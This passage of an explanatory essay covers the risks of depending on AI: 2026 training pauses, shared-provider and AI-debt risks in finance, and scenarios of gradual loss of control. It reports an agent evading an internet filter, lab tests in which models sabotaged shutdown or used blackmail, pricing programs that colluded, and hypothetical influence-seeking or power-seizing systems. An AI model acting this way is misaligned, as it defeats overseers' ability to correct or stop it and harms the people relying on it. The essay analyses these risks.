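Their argument is conceptual, and they do not claim that this loss of control is inevitable. The Pentagon case supports part of their argument. Hegseth had formal authority throughout, but his order took over seven months to carry out. Dependence made this slower and more expensive, but the order still took effect, even though a war was under way and many users opposed it.

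### Pauses and suspensions in 2026

Other stops in 2026 were much quicker. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also delayed its largest planned run of this training until 28 August. OpenAI had recently discovered that its agents had probably carried out a cyberattack. The pause interrupted work on future models, but existing products stayed on sale. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September.

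A second pause followed later that month, after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and would also pause running them with tools. Taken literally, this could cover some everyday use, but the Associated Press described it as a pause in training. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

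These decisions probably cost OpenAI money and delayed its work, but hardly anyone outside the company needed a substitute, because nobody's work depends on a model that has not been released. Stopping a model is least disruptive before release and becomes more disruptive as customers build the model into their own systems. A company that finds a serious problem during training can therefore stop much more easily than one that finds the same problem a year after release.

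The suspension of Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, lasted about 18 days. It tested dependence more closely than a pause in training would, because the model was already finished. But it affected only one of several models on the market, so customers with a second supplier could keep working. Others could postpone some tasks for 18 days, but it would be much harder to postpone them for the 12 to 18 months that Saunders estimated it would take to certify a replacement.

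## How shared AI providers and AI debt can spread a failure

A second supplier protects a firm only if it keeps working when the first one fails. It may not, because many AI products run on the same few models, and those models run in a few cloud companies' data centres. One fault can therefore stop many organisations on the same day.

A failure can also spread through finance. Lenders, pension savers and governments increasingly rely on spending to build AI, and they would lose money if that spending stopped, whether or not they use AI themselves.

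### Ten banks and one provider

Suppose ten banks each use an AI system to approve payments, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious outage in any year. On average, there is one bank outage every ten years, whether the banks use ten unrelated providers or all share one. With unrelated providers, the outages would usually hit one bank at a time, but an outage at a shared provider would hit all ten at once, about once a century.

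| In any one year | Ten independent providers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks with an outage | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of an outage at one or more banks | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance of an outage at three or more banks | about 1 in 8,800 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of an outage at all ten banks | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 100 |

If ten banks each use a separate, independent provider with a 0.01 chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all ten providers fail in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power. If the banks share one provider, they are all affected whenever it fails, so the chance of that is the provider's own chance of failing. Sharing means fewer years in which any bank is affected, but every failure affects all ten.

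If one bank's payments stop, its customers can use another bank's card, but if all ten banks' payments stop, shops can't take card payments and employers can't pay wages. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of banks affected, so that an outage at one bank costs £10 million and an outage at all ten costs £1 billion. The expected damage is then about £1.1 million a year with independent providers and £10 million a year with a shared one.

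In this example, the banks might still be right to share a provider if it failed no more than about once in 900 years, instead of once in 100. A large cloud company can afford better engineers than a small bank, so a big gain in reliability is plausible. But nobody can confirm a failure rate that low from a few years of records.

Banks can also share a provider without knowing it. Suppose ten banks each buy from a different AI company, but all ten companies rent computers from the same cloud company. If each product has a 1% chance of failing, and a fifth of that risk comes from the cloud company, the chance that all ten products fail together is about 1 in 500.

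A shared backup has a similar weakness. If all ten banks plan to switch to the same second provider, that provider needs enough spare chips to serve them all at once, and it has little commercial reason to keep so many idle.

### The CrowdStrike outage and the regulators' warnings

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, which crashed and could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover, much longer than some of its rivals did.

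The CrowdStrike fault did not involve AI. Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers crashed, but many belonged to large organisations that ran important services. The company corrected its mistake within hours, so the length of the disruption depended mainly on how quickly each customer could recover.

An AI company might restore service faster, since it usually runs its models on computers it controls and can repair centrally. But its customers can't speed up the repair, so they can only wait or use their own fallback capacity.

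Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned in an August 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that the financial sector's dependence on a handful of technology providers could undermine confidence in the whole system, Seers reported for Reuters. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

Bailey's most immediate concern was cyberattacks. Advanced AI can find software flaws quickly, and a flaw in a widely used product gives an attacker a way into many institutions. He also wrote that many countries have no system for managing the release of advanced models. His requests to governments included support for the safe release of such models, according to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). As a fallback,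 he wanted financial firms to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", or empty machines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026).

The European Central Bank (ECB) has similar concerns. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, an article in its Financial Stability Review, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned that wide use of AI from a few suppliers could create "too-big-to-fail" problems. A company is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels obliged to rescue it. The term usually refers to banks, but it could also apply to an AI company that many banks rely on.

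In November 2026, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, again named concentrated technology suppliers as a risk to the whole financial system. According to *Vujcic*, a German news report by Bentzien, he added that AI may favour attackers, at least for a while, because banks could face higher costs and tighter restrictions when they use it for defence. Two days later the ECB published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a separate study of AI adoption in finance and the wider economy.

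These warnings describe what could happen but include no estimate of how likely it is. The European Union already supervises the most critical technology suppliers to its financial firms.

### When similar models make the same mistake

Unlike an outage, a shared error of judgement can go unnoticed for years. Suppose ten banks use AI models to predict what share of their loans will default, and each model is typically wrong by 1 percentage point, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the typical error for the ten banks together is 0.32 points. If all ten banks use the same model, the errors don't cancel out, and the typical error for the group is still 1 point.

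Most real cases would fall between these two. For *n* banks of equal size, with a typical error of *σ* at each bank and a correlation of *ρ* between the errors of any two banks, the typical error for the whole group is

*σ* × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*).

The correlation is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. At 0.5, the group's typical error is 0.74 points for ten banks and still 0.71 points for a thousand. Adding more banks therefore gives little protection if their models were trained on similar data and make similar mistakes.

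An inspector who visits one bank at a time could easily miss a flaw in a model that many banks share, because the error looks small and ordinary at each bank. The harm appears when all the banks discover too many bad loans at once and stop lending. Borrowers would suffer too, since anyone the model wrongly rejects at one bank would be rejected at the others.

People also copy each other's mistakes. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors around the world relied on the same few rating agencies, which badly underestimated the risk of American mortgages. Shared AI models make finance more fragile only if their errors are more alike than those of the people and methods they replace. Their errors could be either more alike or less alike, because firms can adapt a model to their own data.

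Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, applied the same reasoning to trading in a speech on 16 November 2026. He said that traders who rely on a few similar models may all react to news in the same way, and that an attacker could use false quotes or news to mislead those models all at once (quoted in Richter, 2026, *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*). Barr also cited theoretical research in which some trading algorithms learned to collude without being told to.

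Simple programs have already disrupted markets by reacting to each other. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. According to the official inquiry, an investment company had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows share prices. The program sold more when trading was busier, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which made the market busier and caused the first program to sell faster.

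An automatic five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover. The cause of the crash is still disputed, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day. The pause did little harm because nobody needs to trade futures during a particular five seconds, but pausing a payment system for a day would do far more.

AI could also speed up bank runs. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports Barr's warning that AI agents acting for ordinary customers could withdraw deposits quickly enough to overwhelm a bank's normal safeguards. Even without such agents, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023. But some people hesitate or don't see the news, which gives a bank time to find cash. Agents that monitor the same signals around the clock would leave it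 less time.

### The debt behind the data centres

Debt can spread a financial failure even if every AI system keeps working. Companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and the loans fall due whether or not customers pay enough for AI.

The Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026 examined this borrowing. For the report, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked market contacts in September and October which risks worried them most. Of the 23 respondents, 20 (87%) named AI, more than any other risk, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). In the Federal Reserve's earlier surveys, the share was 9% in spring 2025, 30% in autumn 2025 and 50% in spring 2026.

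With so few respondents, one person's answer changes the result by more than four points. Besides debt, the respondents' concerns included cyberattacks and a fall in AI profits (Schroeder 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). The survey is good evidence that worry has grown, but it doesn't measure how likely a crisis is.

The borrowing figures are firmer. UA.News' *Fed finds over $3T in off-balance-sheet AI obligations* lists the seven companies whose commitments the Federal Reserve added up: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The amounts in the table overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total.

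| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| New debt for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | over $680 billion |
| Ordinary debt of the seven companies, expected by the end of 2026 | over $800 billion |
| The seven companies' guarantees and contract commitments | over $2 trillion |
| Leases they have signed but that have not yet begun | about $1 trillion |
| The largest US banks' exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers | close to $1 trillion |

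Borrowers issued only $130 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2023. Its share of all new borrowing by financially strong companies outside finance has since grown from less than 6% to about 31%. Outstanding debt of this kind in public markets had passed $1.1 trillion by October, excluding private loans, which are harder to count, according to Ekonomist's *Fed'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026).

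The $3 trillion in guarantees, contracts and leases looks more alarming than it should, because it is the most the companies could owe and it counts payments due many years from now at their full amount. A lease that costs $100 million a year for 15 years counts as $1.5 billion, but at an interest rate of 6%, a company would need only about $970 million today to cover it.

A company that gives a guarantee may never have to pay anything. Suppose a start-up borrows money to buy AI chips, and the chipmaker promises the lender that the chips will still be worth $500 million in three years. If the start-up goes bankrupt at that point and the chips sell for $200 million, the chipmaker owes the lender the $300 million difference. If the start-up repays its loan, the chipmaker owes nothing.

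But many such guarantees could fall due together. Start-ups are most likely to fail when demand for AI disappoints, and lenders would then be selling the same kinds of chips to fewer buyers. Lower resale prices would make every guarantee more expensive to honor. Newer chips could push prices down further.

### Circular financing and forced sales

Some of the money invested in AI returns to the investor as sales. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, and its share price may rise, but no outside customer has paid anything. If the developer never finds enough paying customers, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a buyer.

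Chipmakers and the largest cloud companies have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and smaller cloud companies, according to Barr. He described the money as a small part of the investors' balance sheets but critical to the companies that receive it. Schroeder reports that the Federal Reserve thinks rich companies could absorb losses that would ruin a start-up, which would protect lenders, but that the rich companies' own exposure may be much larger than their reported debt suggests.

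Barr was less worried about direct losses than about investors who buy shares with borrowed money, because the debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital. Suppose a hedge fund has $10 million of its own and borrows $40 million to buy $50 million of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $45 million, and only $5 million of that is the fund's own money. To get back to holding shares worth five times its own money, the fund must sell $20 million of them. If many funds do this, prices fall further and force more sales.

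A fall in AI shares could damage companies that have nothing to do with AI, because funds sell whatever they can to raise cash. Borrowing by the largest hedge funds is the highest since the Federal Reserve began collecting figures in 2013.

Some lenders were already cautious by November. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that borrowers had shelved some planned bond sales, and that the rating agency Moody's had warned that weaker companies might struggle to replace loans due between 2027 and 2029.

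European banks have lent much less. By June 2026, euro area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies that supply the AI industry, and the companies had not yet drawn €11 billion of it, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. Some of the difference is because the ECB uses a narrower definition than the Federal Reserve. According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB considers the banks well placed to absorb a shock and sees more danger among investment funds and other non-bank lenders.

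The ECB also warned that competition from cheaper AI models could disappoint investors. Cheaper models would probably lead more firms to use AI, so firms' operational dependence on it could grow during a financial crash.

### Why savers and governments want the spending to continue

AI investment has been a significant driver of American economic growth in 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's report. Its exact share is hard to establish. The best-known estimate is from the economist Jason Furman, who calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates AI's share because the category includes ordinary computers and software.

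The calculation also leaves out imports. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000. Statisticians subtract imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to American output. Furman also thought that other industries would have grown faster without the AI boom, partly because interest rates would have been lower. If AI investment stopped growing, the economy would therefore probably lose much less than 92% of its growth, though a sudden collapse in that investment could still cause a recession.

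Many people have a direct interest in avoiding a crash in AI share prices. Suppose 30% of a saver's £100,000 pension is in companies whose value depends on AI. If their shares fall by 40%, she loses £12,000. She may not have chosen to invest in AI, because many pension funds buy shares in every large company. Governments also collect less tax when profits, pay and share prices fall. California is especially exposed, since it relies heavily on income tax from high earners and taxes their gains on shares as income.

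These interests make it more expensive for a government to restrict AI. In the earlier example of a possible $3 trillion disaster, if stopping also meant losing another $300 billion of investment and spending, the chance of disaster would have to be at least 20%, instead of 10%, to justify it. A fall in share prices should not count in full, because much of it is a loss on paper rather than of goods or services, but voters whose pensions shrink may not see it that way.

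Users need existing AI systems to keep running, but investors need the industry to grow, because share prices and loans are already based on expected growth. Barnett's proposal to limit new training while letting people keep their existing systems would therefore protect users better than investors. A government could cause a crash by announcing that no company may build a larger AI system, even if it kept every bank's existing system running.

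Investors who own shares in the whole economy have reason to support rules that prevent an AI disaster, because such a disaster would also destroy much of the value of their savings.

### Earlier booms and crashes

Earlier investment booms collapsed without permanently tying governments to the investors. America's railway boom ended in the Panic of 1873, and the telecommunications boom of the 1990s also ended in a crash. An opinion article in Capital Ethiopia (2026) notes that both technologies were transformative, but that shareholders and lenders lost their money because investment had outpaced any plausible near-term return. The US government did not rescue WorldCom's shareholders when the telecommunications company filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and the company's network kept running while the courts reorganised its debts.

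On this view, the financial stake in AI will last only as long as the boom. Savers who have lost their money have less reason to defend the industry. A crash might make restrictions easier to pass, because there would be less investment left to protect.

The comparison with telecommunications may become less reassuring. Barr said the largest cloud companies' spending and borrowing since 2020 had not yet overtaken that of the telecommunications boom but might soon. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports that he also said there may be no crash, and that demand for AI could use all the capacity now being built.

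People relied on railways more after the 1873 crash than before it, and on the internet more after the crash that ended in 2002. Governments are less willing to let a company fail when the public needs its services every day. In 2008 they rescued large banks partly because households and firms could not manage without deposits and payments. Governments are more likely to rescue an AI company if hospitals, banks and tax offices cannot work without it and no court could keep its systems running through a bankruptcy.

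An AI crash would also leave different assets behind. An opinion article on interest.co.nz argues that AI investment, unlike investment in railways and fibre-optic cables, does not leave durable assets. This is truer of the chips, which make up most of a data centre's cost, than of its buildings and power lines. Some of the fibre laid in the 1990s sat unused for years until demand caught up, but AI chips would lose much of their value during such a wait. Users might have a few years of cheap computing after a crash, but their suppliers might then be unable to afford to replace the chips as they wore out.

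## How a superintelligent system could become part of the economy

A superintelligent system would probably enter the economy by doing paid work better or more cheaply than the alternatives. Firms and governments would have the same reasons to give it work, and the same difficulty taking it back, as they do with today's AI systems. Nobody has built a superintelligent system, so researchers rely on scenarios, economic models and experiments with weaker agents. These can show which steps would have to happen, but they give little idea of how likely the whole sequence is.

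### When nobody can check the work

Someone who can't judge her tax adviser's work can ask a second adviser. If a system were more capable than every person, no human expert could give that second opinion. People could still check some results. A mathematician can often follow a proof that she could not have found, and a hospital can count how many patients recover. A pension policy or a new law is much harder to check because its effects may take decades to appear.

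Human review could make the results worse. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Zhong in which a decision passes through several people or machines, each of which may correct a mistake or add one. The model ranks them by their chance of correcting an existing mistake divided by their chance of introducing a new one. Whoever has the highest ratio should decide last, which today usually means a person.

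Suppose a superintelligence settles a million insurance claims and gets one wrong, while a human reviewer wrongly overrules 1% of correct decisions. The review would remove at most one mistake and add about 10,000. An insurer that kept the reviewer would need a reason other than accuracy, such as a law that requires a person to answer for each decision. The insurer might also worry that the system's standard for a correct decision differed from its customers'.

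No trained staff could fully replace a superintelligence, and the system could foresee how dependent on it an organization would become. The managers of an insurance office might discover only during an outage that nobody remembers how to settle a claim. The system could work out years earlier when the last trained claims handler would leave, and how much the office would then give up to keep the system running. If the managers asked whether to keep training handlers, its answer would affect how easily they could replace it. The advice might be honest, but the managers could not confirm this by checking the reasoning themselves.

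### One dominant system or many competing ones

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes two structures that could follow. In one, which he calls a singleton, a single decision-making body has the final say over the whole world. This could be an AI system or a government that controls one. A singleton might arise if one project got so far ahead that it could stop every rival from catching up.

People would then have no other supplier to turn to, whereas the Pentagon had others when it removed Claude. This could work out well if the dominant system had good aims, since no competitor would push it to cut corners. But if its aims were bad, nobody could correct them, and if it obeyed a small group, everyone else would depend on that group.

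In the structure Bostrom calls multipolar, many AI systems compete and human labour is a small part of the economy. Firms can copy a digital worker as easily as any other software, so they add copies until one more would earn only what it costs to run. Wages for people who do the same work fall to about that running cost. Bostrom compares these workers to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. People would have to live mainly on their assets or government payments, though even a small share of a vastly larger economy could make them rich.

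Hardly anyone in a multipolar economy could do without AI suppliers altogether, even though anyone could leave a particular one. People's income would also depend indirectly on AI systems, because rents and dividends are worth something only while courts, banks and tax offices protect property, and AI systems would do much of those institutions' work.

An economy with many AI systems could come to be dominated by one or a few. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the argument that if a singleton is possible, starting with many systems would do little to prevent one later. Hadfield and Koh give an economic reason to expect concentration. Human firms stop growing partly because people communicate slowly and need supervision, but AI agents can share information almost instantly. In one model they describe, as the cost of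 running unrelated businesses together falls, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few giants that span many industries. They add that large firms don't always have the power to raise prices or harm consumers.

### Christiano's account of failure by measurement

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), described how people could lose control without any sudden takeover. The first part of his *What failure looks like* (2019) is about proxies, which are measures that stand in for a goal. A police force wants less crime but can count only reported crime, which also falls when victims stop reporting it. Christiano's argument has seven steps:

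1. Developers improve AI systems by trial and error, which works best when they can measure success quickly.
2. Firms and governments give these systems measurable targets, such as profit or reported crime.
3. The systems find ways to improve the score without achieving the goal, for example by manipulating customers or hiding failures.
4. People notice, so they choose better measures and ban particular tricks. This works for a while.
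5. The systems become too complicated for people to correct unaided. People hand the correcting to other AI systems, which they also judge by measurable targets.
6. Reform gets harder, because it threatens the targets that millions of systems pursue. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.
7. People can no longer change the direction of society, although many of them are still getting richer and no single event marks the loss.

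The early steps are already happening on a small scale. One software company set a target for merged code, and the amount it merged doubled while human review declined.

Step 5 is the weakest, because AI systems might also help people pursue goals that are hard to measure. One system could explain what another was doing, or help voters think through what they want from a policy. Christiano has accepted that the bias towards measurable goals comes from current training methods and is not a necessary feature of AI. But people would still have to tell a true explanation from one that merely convinced them, and training by trial and error rewards both. Christiano wrote in 2019 that his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

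### Critch's production web

Two years later, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a failure driven by competition between firms in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He called the network of firms in his story a production web. It develops as follows:

1. Software companies sell tools that can do most of a manager's job.
2. Firms that use the tools produce more and make deals faster. Their competitors must copy them or fall behind.
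3. Highly automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until together they need nothing from firms outside the network.
4. People receive plentiful cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the firms do any harm. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business to countries without them.
5. Company boards can no longer tell whether their firms serve people or only keep them content. By now, so many people depend on the firms that a government could not shut them down without something like a civil war.
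6. The firms no longer need people's approval, and less of what they produce benefits anyone. They use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines do not, until people cannot survive.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, firms automate engineering before management, and in another, the banks automate too instead of being bypassed. Competition leads to the same ending in every version. He concludes that fixing or stopping a single company would not be enough, since another would take its place.

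Step 6 is the weakest. Christiano asked why firms that belong to people would stop paying them. A firm can automate everything, produce as efficiently as its rivals and still hand the proceeds to its shareholders. Critch replied that each board would let its automated chief executive consult it less often, because consultation slows the firm down, even though it would want the other boards to stop doing this. Christiano answered that a system that uses this freedom to drift from what its owners want is misaligned, so the story still depends on a failure of alignment.

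Giving people a small share of profits would barely slow the growth of automated firms. Suppose two groups of these firms each grow by 10% a year when they reinvest all their profits, but one gives 1% of its profits to people and so grows by 9.9%. After 50 years, the group that gives nothing would be less than 5% larger. If the economy had grown a hundredfold, 1% of its output would equal everything the world produces today. The cost of supporting people would therefore not by itself force competing firms to abandon them. Critch accepts that the long-run cost is tiny, but he thinks firms that ignore human values could gain a decisive lead early on, when speed matters most.

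The researcher Carl Shulman thought governments would intervene. He estimated that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about two fifths of the world's output and have an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. He argued that these powers could force companies to slow down, and that reasonably honest AI advisers would warn their leaders of the danger. Critch was less confident. He put the chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%. These were personal estimates, and he said both had fallen over the previous three years. Critch's scenario would happen only if governments failed as well as firms, so it is less likely than the first four steps suggest.

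### Good service and deliberate influence

A system can become indispensable simply because it works well. Hospitals bought electricity because it was useful and gradually became unable to manage without it, though electricity companies had not planned this. An AI system could become indispensable in the same way, through thousands of separate purchasing decisions, without anyone planning it.

Alternatively, a system could seek such a position because it would help with some other goal. Bostrom made the same argument about self-preservation. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a system could do this without being hostile to people. They also stress that whether it would do so depends on the system and the limits placed on it, and that a capable AI need not seek power at all.

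The second part of Christiano's account explains why training might produce systems that seek influence. Developers keep whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well to get more work and trust. At first, it would therefore behave much like a system that aimed only to do its job. Christiano expects a sudden change once society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then gain more from a breakdown than from continued cooperation. He thinks this would most likely happen during a war, natural disaster or other crisis, when people are least able to recover.

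Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Influence would be useful for many goals, which suggests that such systems could be common. But developers train systems in small steps, so a system might learn to do what people intend before it was capable of long-term strategy. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and in which Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These tests show that present systems can resist being stopped, but not that any system has planned to make itself indispensable.

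If a system advises a firm against keeping a backup workforce, the firm may be unable to tell whether the system is protecting its position or has correctly worked out that the workforce costs too much. An outage would do the same harm in either case, so people have reason to decide on fallback capacity without relying on the system's advice. The difference matters most when the firm tries to remove the system. A system that a firm depends on only because it works well would do nothing to prevent its removal, and might even help train its replacement.

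### AI agents as buyers, sellers and negotiators

For any of these scenarios to happen, AI agents would have to trade on a large scale. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, expect this to happen without anyone planning it. They classify agent economies by whether people designed them deliberately and by how easily events inside them affect the ordinary economy. An experimental market with play money is deliberate and well isolated from the ordinary economy. Millions of shopping assistants spending their users' wages would be unplanned and fully connected to it. A crash among them could spread as the flash crash of 2010 did, but beyond the stock market.

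One proposal would give AI agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money, to slow the spread of a crisis. But a fully sealed market would be useless, because the agents could not buy anything that people want. No single company can decide how open the system is, since this depends on what all the others do.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents should own assets and make binding agreements through blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers that no central authority runs. Each agent would have an identity and a digital wallet independent of any human operator. Nobody has tested this at scale. The design would remove one of the simplest controls people have over an agent, which is to stop paying its bills.

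Experiments with agents give mixed results, but in several studies that Hadfield and Koh review, pricing programs in simulated markets learned to keep prices above the competitive level without ever communicating. German petrol stations that began using pricing algorithms in 2017 provide evidence of this outside the laboratory. One explanation is a flaw in how the programs learn: a trading program that tries an aggressive strategy and has bad luck may never try it again. If every program learns the same caution, they all stop competing hard.

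Language models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game that the two insurers faced. They did worse in a game where both players gain by making the same choice but each prefers a different one. Tomašev and colleagues report that when AI assistants negotiated for users, the more capable assistants got better deals. People who can afford the best assistant could therefore gain a little from every purchase, and they might feel unable to give it up while others kept theirs.

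Agents also made basic commercial mistakes. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some goods below cost. Later that year, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace, in which buyers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as offering a better product. Developers have released much stronger models since, so these failures are weak evidence of what agents can do now, but they show that agents can distort a market without bad intentions.

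The most extreme result comes from an economic model by Ely and Szentes, in which all economic activity eventually consists of machines making machines and human consumption falls to zero. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or more machines. A few "mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest, buyers can't reliably tell them apart, and the mutants eventually take over. In a simplified example, if one machine in a thousand is a mutant, and the number of mutants grows by 10% a year while the number of ordinary machines stays the same, mutants become the majority after about 73 years.

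This is a mathematical version of the last step in Critch's story. It shows that the step works only if nobody can tell, from prices or by other means, which machines serve people. The result would not follow if inspectors could identify and remove mutants faster than they multiplied.

### Rival systems, slow factories and legal rights

One objection to these scenarios is that AI systems could keep each other in check. In a comment on Christiano's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and would therefore police the others. He pointed out that every world leader could in theory launch a coup on the same day, but this doesn't make it likely. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that simultaneous power grabs can happen without an agreement, citing early twentieth-century China, where many military commanders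 became warlords at about the same time.

The market experiments support both sides. Agents with different owners do compete, but the pricing programs came to collude without being told to. AI agents may also be able to read each other's code before acting, which people cannot do with each other's minds. Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work in which this lets two programs cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Such cooperation would be welcome between two firms that wanted to keep their safety checks, but not between an AI system and the one meant to inspect it. Rivalry therefore protects people best when the systems have different designs and their owners have no shared interest in hiding problems.

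Physical production is also slow. A chip factory takes years to build. If the number of factories doubled every three years, one factory would become a thousand in about 30 years. In Critch's fastest version of the production web, factories take six hours to build and each produces five more a day, so one becomes more than a thousand within four days. The slower rate would give governments far more time to notice and respond.

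This objection is strong against the fast versions but weaker against dependence in general. An AI system could take over claims, payments and government paperwork using existing computers. Thirty years is also long enough for nearly all the people who know how to do the work by hand to retire. A slow build-up helps only if someone uses the time to maintain fallback capacity.

Trade could give AI systems a reason to cooperate with people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and human-level AI systems with different goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better by disabling the other first. They propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. Both sides could then make many small, profitable deals, and the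 prospect of future deals would make peace worth more than conflict.

Suppose an AI system earns £5 billion a year by trading with people, and values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. Its future trade is then worth £50 billion to it. If it could instead try to seize £80 billion, with a 50% chance of success and nothing if it failed, the attempt would be worth only £40 billion on average, so the system would do better to keep trading. If its chance of success were 90%, the attempt would be worth £72 billion, and the income from trade would no longer be enough to deter it.

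The argument that trade would keep the peace between AI systems and people is stronger for human-level systems than for a superintelligence, which might be more likely to win a conflict and have less to gain from human labour. Trade could still keep the peace if people owned things the system needed, such as land or power stations, and could make them hard to seize. An attack would also be less likely to succeed if rival AI systems punished it.

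Legal rights could make AI agents more accountable too. Hadfield and Koh note that if an agent could be sued in its own name, it would need assets that a court could seize to compensate its victims. The alternative is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for what it does, but the law rarely holds people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control.

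The same rights would make an AI system harder to remove. An office that rented its building from an AI system, or owed it money, could not end that relationship as easily as it cancels software. A government that wanted to stop an AI system with legal rights would have to take away its property and break its contracts, as well as find a substitute for its work.

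## What automating most work would do to economic growth

If AI did most of the world's work, global wealth would depend largely on the work still left for people. Economists who study the question use similar equations, but their answers range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to output that becomes infinite within decades. They disagree about how much the remaining tasks would limit total output, and how soon machines could do those tasks too.

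### The task model

At the insurance office, an AI system that proposed payments instantly could not settle claims faster than people could check them. Economists apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. They treat output as the combined result of many tasks, such as growing food, driving lorries and nursing patients. They assume that firms give each task to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper, as the office did with its claims.

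The elasticity of substitution, written *σ* (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is 0, firms must combine tasks in fixed proportions, so extra work on one task is useless without extra work on the rest. Between 0 and 1, extra work on one task helps somewhat, but a scarce task still limits total output. At 1 or above, increasing one task without limit raises output without limit. A bottleneck task, or "weak link", is one that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become.

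Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, set out a version of this model that they trace to the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. If there are *n* equally important tasks, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the amounts done of each, output is

*Y* = [(*x*₁^*ρ* + *x*₂^*ρ* + … + *x*ₙ^*ρ*) / *n*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

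When *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

*Y* = *n* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*ₙ).

Suppose an economy has ten equal tasks and 100 workers, who each do one unit of work a day. With ten workers on each task, output is 10. Then suppose machines can do five of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. Those five drop out of the formula, because 1 divided by an enormous number is almost zero. The 100 workers move to the other five tasks, 20 to each, and output rises to 10 / (5/20) = 40, four times the original level. If machines do nine tasks, all 100 workers move to the last one and output is 1,000, a hundred times the original level.

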